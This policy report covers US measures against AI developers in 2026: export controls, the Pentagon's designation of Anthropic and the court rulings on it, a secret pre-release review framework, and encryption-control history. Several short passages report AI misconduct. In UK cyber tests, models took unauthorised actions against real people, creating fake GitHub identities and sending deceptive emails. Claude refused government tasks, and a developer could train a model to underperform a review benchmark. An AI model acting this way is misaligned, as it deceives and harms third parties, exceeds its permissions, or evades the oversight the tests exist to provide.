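A bill that has passed only one chamber doesn't settle the meaning of a law Congress enacted in 2018. Some members may have thought BIS already had the power and wanted to remove any doubt. But the bill fits everything BIS had published on the subject, including its cloud opinions and its 2016 rule. Even the BIS rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad requires a licence for sending the chips to the data centre and doesn't treat the rental itself as an export.

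### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology startup and Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Its complaint claims a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it had made an integral part of its platform (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion also claims that each day without the model was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*).

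Legion argued that neither ECRA nor the emergency powers law authorised the order. It also invoked the Berman Amendment and the major questions doctrine. ECRA rules out most ordinary challenges to export controls, so it made sense to claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Legion would first have had to show that the order caused its losses. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, not to Legion, and he didn't forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, so the government could have blamed Anthropic's decision to shut Fable down for everyone. Legion could have answered that the shutdown was the predictable result of the order, and that officials had asked for exactly that a few hours earlier. Legion also had employees in Canada, whom the order would have affected even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans.

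The judge never ruled on whether the order was lawful, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued and Legion dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

### Why orders like this seldom reach judgment

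Federal courts decide only live disputes, and once Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, a judge had no order left to vacate. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties but end too quickly for a ruling. Legion might have qualified, because Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But Legion would have had to keep paying lawyers to challenge a restriction that no longer affected it.

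Normally only the recipient sees one of these letters, which makes a legal challenge less likely. Legion could read the order's terms only because Bloomberg had published the letter a week earlier. The recipient has good reasons not to sue, since it may need licences from BIS for years and negotiating can restore its sales faster than suing. Anthropic began negotiating the day after the shutdown and had both models back in less than three weeks. By contrast, it went to court over the Pentagon's supply chain designation, which lasted long enough for judges to consider it.

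In the chip industry, public rules have often followed "is informed" letters, so a rule may have replaced a letter by the time a court could consider it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's July hearing that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic's competitors can't safely ignore the legal theory behind the June letter, even though Commerce has never had to defend it in court.

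## Why did the Pentagon call an AI company a supply chain risk?

The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. A federal judge in California has since found that the government illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, while a federal appeals court in Washington has upheld the company's exclusion under a separate law.

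### The contract talks

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the talks, based on emails and sworn statements that both sides filed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always banned the two uses later in dispute. Officials had not treated those bans as a security risk.

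In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the point by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until March. Amodei thought that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI allowed kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei said he based these limits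 on knowing how the company's models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the military runs operations.

Michael objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Their argument has some force because officials, unlike Amodei, answer to the president and Congress for how they fight. People can also disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and a commander can't easily settle that during an operation. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

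The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic could fairly ask what harm the bans would do in that case. The department could answer that its plans might change, and that it doesn't want to need a supplier's permission if they do.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be sincere, since one meant removing Claude from military systems as a danger and the other meant forcing Anthropic to supply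 it as essential. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and nobody disputes that the department was free to do so.

### What the government banned

President Trump and Hegseth announced their response on social media on 27 February. Hegseth completed the formal paperwork under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic did not receive one of the documents until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

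| Measure | What it barred | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Use of Anthropic's technology by any federal agency, with up to six months to phase it out | The California court ruled against most of the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Any commercial activity with Anthropic by companies that do business with the military | The California court held it unlawful |
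| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems, whether it was a contractor or a subcontractor | The California court held it unlawful |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Claude in the department's information systems, including through contractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Hegseth's post was by far the broadest of these for private companies. Read literally, it would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this, but Hegseth never withdrew the post.

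### The California rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both a federal court in California and the D.C. Circuit, because Congress sends challenges under section 4713 straight to the D.C. Circuit. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, blocked the two posts and the section 3252 designation while she considered the case. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

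Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. The bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare had been in place for two years without any documented concern about the supply chain. Officials first raised that concern after the dispute reached the press, and they announced the sanctions the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

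The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It also argued that it would have been unlikely to keep negotiating after the company's public statements if it had been acting because of them. Lin thought the negotiations counted against the government. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here", which she thought no official who really feared sabotage would have written. Michael may have been using the designation to bargain, but the statute doesn't allow that either.

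Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no meaningful chance to respond before imposing the sanctions. This mattered because the department had misunderstood the technology. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. To change the model, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department would test before using.

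The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. The department had some reason to worry, because testers can miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. But the same worry applies to any AI supplier, and the department conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, so its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

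Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at an "adversary" who covertly sabotages or subverts a system, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit this description. The department had also broken its own procedures. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while negotiating the contract. Hegseth made the legally required declaration that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. He discussed no alternatives in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees.

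The Pentagon's obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement rules and remove Claude from its systems with Anthropic's help. The government argued that those rules would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem. The case is therefore good evidence for the prediction that security agencies choose blunt remedies.

Anthropic lost one significant claim because Lin was not persuaded that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. She also ruled for the agencies that had taken no action and, on one further claim, for some that had taken only interim steps.

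### The D.C. Circuit rulings

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they considered it, but agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk quotes them as saying that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", which they weighed against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Contractors therefore still couldn't use Claude on defence contracts, even though Lin had blocked the other measures.

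At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that Claude's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in its maker could be enough to make it a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

The D.C. Circuit split the same way on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. He noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

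Section 4713 is broader than section 3252, which refers to an adversary. It covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The majority gave these words their dictionary meanings, under which a supplier can manipulate a product without a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

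Henderson dissented. She read the same list of verbs, which begins with "sabotage", as describing deliberate subversion by deception. She argued that the majority's reading makes any contractor a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. Her reading fits the rest of the list better, since a supplier would hide sabotage, malicious functions and data theft. The majority's best textual argument is that Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where it could have written "adversary".

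The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It found no due process violation because the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then given it a fair chance to contest them.

The two judgments don't formally conflict, because they concern different measures under different statutes. Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which contained insults and much wider bans. But the courts disagreed about the department's motives and about how far judges should defer to it on national security.

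On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the D.C. Circuit panel or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those with no bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

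### Was the safety restriction itself the risk?

Safety regulators usually intervene because a product has too few safeguards, and the Commerce Department based its June order on a similar complaint about Fable 5. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had penalised the same company for insisting on too many limits.

Michael's memo largely supports this reading. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms", and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". But he also called the bans a problem that was "potentially manageable" at first. He said the risk grew because Anthropic wanted a say in operations, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned how the military had used Claude.

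That last complaint concerned a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation, and before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The restrictions were therefore only part of the department's explanation and, if Lin is right, not the main part.

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Katsas of the D.C. Circuit as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. The evidence for this is thin. The bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems. The best-documented refusal by Claude involved the Centers for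 Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas had to infer that because Anthropic trains some limits into its models, it might train in these two. Anthropic could do so, but the government had no specific evidence that it had tried or planned to.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, a presidential directive, calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The department can argue that a model is not steerable if it refuses a lawful order, and not controllable if its maker can veto how the military uses it. Anthropic can argue that a model that might choose the wrong target is not reliable, and that its developer should say so. But a contractual ban does not change how a model behaves, so the ban did not make Claude any less steerable. The memorandum's criteria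 would justify testing Claude on military tasks, which the department was already doing, and rejecting it if it refused too many orders or made too many mistakes. They are a much weaker reason for excluding a model because of what its maker wrote in a contract or told the press.

An outside brief in the California case, *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards themselves as design choices. Lin did not need to decide that, because she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Even her ruling therefore gives a developer's statements about its safety limits more protection than the limits themselves.

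### Suppliers and other AI companies

Many companies build Claude into products they sell to the government, and they had to react before any court had ruled. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the sanctions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the FDA, a civilian agency. Trade associations told Lin that their members' contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that there was no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it half or more of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

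The Justice Department later described a narrower ban in court. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the department said contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon and, under the section 3252 designation, even as a general tool to write software for a national security system. Customers might have been less alarmed if the department had said this in February. The September ruling, which concerned the other statute, has made contractors cautious again. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

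The government kept working with Anthropic. The NSA began using Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited, even though its parent, the Defense Department, was officially treating Anthropic's products as an unacceptable risk.

Other laboratories face the same demand, because Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services. He told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though he had an obvious interest in belittling a rival's deal. A safeguard that the Pentagon has accepted is probably safe under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, since Katsas was worried about a supplier blocking work that the department considers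 authorised. A laboratory that insists on a limit the Pentagon rejects now risks losing its own contract, and the department can also bar other contractors from using its models in defence work. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

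## How does the pre-release review led by security agencies work, and why are its rules secret?

The export controls and the Pentagon's designation both affected models that customers were already using. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the government examine a powerful model before release if the developer agrees. The White House finished the detailed rules for this review at the end of July and showed them to a small group of companies, but it has refused to publish them. Its reasons for keeping the rules secret are much weaker than its good reasons for keeping some of the tests secret.

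### The procedure in the order

The review starts from a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model performs tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop it and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the NSA director makes this decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials. The order doesn't make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also applies it to each model.

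A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against misuse by insiders. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, to give defenders a head start. A power company, for instance, could use the model to find and repair flaws in its software before attackers have a model just as good.

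An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the White House dropped that after companies complained of overregulation. The public may still wait much longer than 30 days for a covered model, because the 30 days end when the trusted partners get it. A developer could give a model to the government on 1 September and to its partners on 1 October, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have it before the public does.

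The order also doesn't specify what should happen if the reviewers find something dangerous. It sets no standard that a model has to meet and gives nobody the power to refuse a release. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA director has nowhere to appeal. But every department keeps its existing powers, so BIS could still use export law against a developer that ignored the voluntary process, as its head reminded Congress in July.

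NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a minor formal role. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult NIST about the threshold. CAISI does more in practice. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes it as playing a role in testing models before deployment.

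### What the framework reportedly adds

The order left the details to a framework that was due by 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the finished version with these companies and a few others, including Meta and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on that meeting.

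Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. "National security risks" also sounds broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. Officials might therefore be able to review a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

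Open-weight models are exempt from the review, although reviewing them before release matters most because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Officials may have reasoned that Chinese developers would never submit their open models, so a review would burden only American developers. The exemption hasn't reassured everyone who works with open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

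Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testers can then examine something close to what the public will use, including its safeguards. But if they find a serious flaw in the fourth week, the developer must either delay its launch or release a model it knows the government is worried about.

During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment that logs who uses it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a significant restriction, because companies use unreleased models in their own work, and many earlier proposals for governing AI have ignored this internal use. But the executive order asks for protection against insiders when the government has access, so the limit might apply to government employees instead. The text of the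 rules would show which employees are meant, but it is secret.

### The first reviews

The White House was influencing releases before the framework was ready. Semafor reported that in June it asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to users the government approved. OpenAI kept the model to a limited preview, and the government cleared it in July.

The practice continued after that. In October a records lawsuit forced the government to list 28 messages it had sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The messages named the trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. Most are emails, and one is a letter from Commerce, possibly the 26 June letter that let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again.

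The government hasn't released the messages or said which companies and models they concern. The messages show that officials were approving individual customers throughout the summer, but not whether officials rejected any or how long companies had to wait. They also don't cover releases in October, November or December. The last message is dated two days after the government and the plaintiff told the court which records the case would cover, so the messages probably stop in September because the search ended then, not because the approvals did.

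### Voluntary review or licence?

Critics on both sides of the debate over regulation think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also describes it as de facto licensing. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit behind the records lawsuit, argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that officials now decide whose models go on sale and who may use them.

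The timing supports them. Commerce was still keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market when news of the request to OpenAI came out, so OpenAI's executives could see what the government might do to a company that displeased it. In July, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the order against Anthropic might affect other companies' compliance with the review.

The administration's defenders can reply that the review is not legally binding. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone in June without breaking any law, whereas Anthropic's executives risked prosecution if they kept serving foreigners after the Commerce letter. Companies may also want the review for their own reasons. If a model later helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack, its developer will be glad that the NSA saw the model before release. The Congressional Research Service warned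 that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, which suggests that they have a choice.

The two best-known cases don't show what happens to a developer that releases a covered model without a review. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, and Anthropic says the government had tested Fable 5 before its release. If the government did nothing to a developer that skipped the review, the scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. But as long as BIS can repeat what it did in June, a request from the White House probably feels much like an order to the few companies with frontier models.

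The scheme also lacks the protections that the FDA must give drug companies. If OpenAI had thought its limited preview was lasting too long, it would have had no deadline to cite and no formal decision to appeal.

Keeping the framework voluntary also makes it easier to keep secret. An agency normally has to publish a rule before enforcing it. The framework formally binds nobody, so the White House can treat it as a private arrangement with the participating companies.

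### CAISI stops publishing

A week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, the Associated Press reported as fact that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not respond to specific questions about the unit. The halt is well established, but the evidence that someone ordered it comes from unnamed sources.

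In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to reconsider (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and suggested that the NSA and CAISI work together, with CAISI publishing its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

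Both CAISI evaluations that Budd cites are of DeepSeek models. CAISI had also been testing American models, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the government's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the results. The public may therefore have lost less information about American models from the halt than critics assume. The halt also seems to have stopped reports that the government had a strong reason to publish, since officials want buyers to avoid Chinese models.

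Since the halt, the public has had to rely on companies for CAISI's conclusions. Anthropic, for example, announced on 30 June that CAISI's researchers thought highly of its safeguards. A company has little reason to publish a bad result, so the public is likely to hear mostly about good ones.

CAISI has also lost some of its distance from the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters relayed a report in October that three senior CAISI officials would move there because of problems coordinating with Commerce. The administration has also renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear that officials could now tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more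 than the $10 million a year it gets now. It has had no permanent director since its last one resigned after a few months.

### The lawsuit over the framework

A White House official told Axios in August that the framework is unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it "to everyone". Protect Democracy requested a copy on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to see federal records unless an exemption applies. It asked four agencies to handle its request urgently, according to a court declaration (Protect Democracy, 2026). It sued the agencies on 1 September over what its lawyers called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*).

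Later that month Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement.

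The government did have to describe each record it withheld. Bot Mutiny reports that the framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The only record about the scheme's legal authority is a draft of the executive order from May, which includes some discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The other 28 records are the messages about trusted partners. The government described none of the records as containing terms for GOLD EAGLE.

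Some of the government's grounds for withholding the framework are hard to accept. One exemption it cited covers only properly classified documents. In August, the White House official defended keeping the framework private even though it was unclassified, but in October the government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Either someone classified the framework after August, or the official was mistaken.

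The government also relied on a 2015 law that protects information companies share with it about cyber threats. It's hard to see how this law could cover seven pages of the government's own rules, unless they repeat what a company told officials in confidence.

Another exemption protects internal deliberations and communications with the president. Courts let agencies keep drafts and advice private so that officials can speak freely. But in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) the Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to final decisions that an agency applies as its working law. The framework was finished before the government presented it to companies. A judge might also doubt that a document officials have gone over with Nvidia is a confidential communication with the president.

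The government has a better case for withholding the names of trusted partners. It says it took the names from confidential customer lists, which a company could reasonably expect the government to protect. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these arguments.

### Which parts need to be secret?

A cyber benchmark loses much of its value once people know what is in it. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may have already seen the answers to a published test. A high score on this benchmark also leads to a government review, so a developer that wanted to avoid one could train its model to fail those particular tasks while leaving it just as dangerous at everything else.

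Some tasks may also involve unfixed flaws, and publishing those tasks would show attackers how to break into real systems. Officials may have chosen other tasks based on intelligence about what a foreign government was trying to do. If that government saw the test, it might work out who had revealed its plans.

These arguments justify keeping the test secret, but not the rules for using it. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still tell learners what counts as a failure. The table groups the parts of the review by what someone could do with them.

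| Part of the review | How someone could misuse it | What outsiders lose if it is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Train a model to pass or fail them, or copy the attacks | Little, if independent experts with clearances can check them |
| Intelligence about attackers | Identify the source | Little |
| The score that makes a model "covered" | Design a model to fall just short | A way to check that similar models get similar treatment |
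| Names of trusted partners | Break into one of them to reach the model | A way to spot favouritism |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Tailor an application to them | A way for rejected companies to argue their case |
| Deadlines, decision-makers and appeals | Very little | A way to hold the reviewers to their own rules |

The threshold is the most difficult of these. Publishing it would help a developer stay just below it, but the order already allows the government to share its assessments with developers, who have the strongest motive to evade the threshold. A hospital or a university can't build a frontier model, so there is less reason to keep the threshold from them. The government could still argue that foreign intelligence services would learn from an exact number what the NSA considers dangerous.

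Secrecy about the rules is much harder to defend. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants more transparent and enforceable rules for AI, objects, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." If the reviewers missed an obvious danger or ignored their own deadlines, nobody outside the review could notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues against relying entirely on faith in institutions where verifiable evidence is needed.

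Large companies probably benefit from the secrecy too. The three that commented on the draft knew what was coming and could try to change it, while companies outside the process have had to guess, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). This matters less for a small company whose models are too weak for the review to cover than for one that is catching up with the leaders. That company has to decide now whether to keep its next model closed, without knowing how officials define "state-of-the-art".

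Officials can also show favouritism more easily when nobody can see how they choose. Early access to the best model could be worth a lot to a cybersecurity firm, and a firm that didn't get it can't tell whether officials doubted its security or simply preferred a competitor. Suspicion is reasonable because a federal judge found in August that the administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic. If the government published its criteria and how many organisations it had accepted and rejected, outsiders could look for signs of favouritism without learning any names.

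The refusal to publish the framework fits the prediction that trade and security agencies will be more secretive than a safety regulator, but the White House made that decision, and its official didn't say that publication would help an adversary. BIS has published long, detailed rules on exporting AI chips, even though foreign buyers study them for loopholes. A security mission can explain why the benchmark is classified, but the framework's secrecy may owe at least as much to the White House's wish to deal with companies privately.

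### What Britain publishes

Testers can focus on security and still publish their findings, as Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does. The institute, part of the government's science and technology department, changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. It tests many of the same American models as CAISI.

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that two of those models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests the month before. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute admitted that it had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and that it didn't fully understand why they had targeted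 real people and organisations.

The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents. Nolan adds that it said it was building new network controls and real-time monitoring to catch similar behaviour earlier. A disclosure like this can help other laboratories make their own tests safer without giving attackers a new way into anyone's network. This one also embarrassed the institute and two companies whose cooperation it needs.

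The comparison with UK AISI isn't entirely fair to the Americans. UK AISI doesn't decide who may use a model, so it has no list of approved customers to protect. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, and many of its staff are researchers, who build their careers on published work, while intelligence agencies reward people for keeping secrets. CAISI is the closer comparison, because it was already concentrating on security when it published an evaluation of a DeepSeek model in May 2026. It stopped publishing only after the White House put the NSA and other security agencies in charge of reviewing models.

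The secrecy also affects the British institute, which can test American models before release only if developers are free to share them. Axios found it unclear whether foreign governments can qualify as trusted partners, and the British government didn't respond when Axios asked.

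## Are the remedies blunt? The record with encryption, satellites and security software

In June 2026 Commerce could have exempted vetted American companies from its order, and in March the Pentagon could have replaced Claude through ordinary procurement. Both chose broader measures. Two actions against one company in one year can't show that trade and security agencies usually behave this way, but export controls on technology go back decades. American officials began with broad controls, or proposals for them, on encryption, commercial satellites and software for breaking into computers, and then took years to narrow them. Which agency was in charge explains less of this than the theory predicts, because presidents and Congress were responsible for some of the broadest restrictions.

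### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible values, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. Until 1996 the State Department licensed encryption exports under the same rules as weapons. The reason, according to a State Department official whom Judge Fletcher (1999) quotes in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, was that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets hide information from the US government. Stronger protection for users therefore made a product look more dangerous to the officials who licensed it.

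The case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he needed one for the program, the academic paper describing it and his plain-English instructions. He sued after a long exchange of letters left it unclear what the rules covered.

In November 1996 President Clinton moved export controls on all but military encryption to the Commerce Department. Commerce promotes exports, but the conditions in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996) made it unlikely to relax the controls. Commerce did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere, and exporters couldn't raise the question in court. The Justice Department also got a vote on the committees that reviewed licences.

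BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, described its 1996 rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, as a "continuity of controls". The rule required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a few exceptions. A company could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a one-time review, which could take as little as a week. For 56-bit products, it also had to promise to support key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read customers' data without the customers' knowledge. Commerce checked the company's progress every six months. These conditions were milder than a ban, but they gave Commerce influence over products that companies hadn't built yet. Commerce made a similar bargain in June 2026, when it got promises from Anthropic about future models.

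The rule also required a licence for encryption source code on a diskette but not for the same code in a printed book. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into computers.

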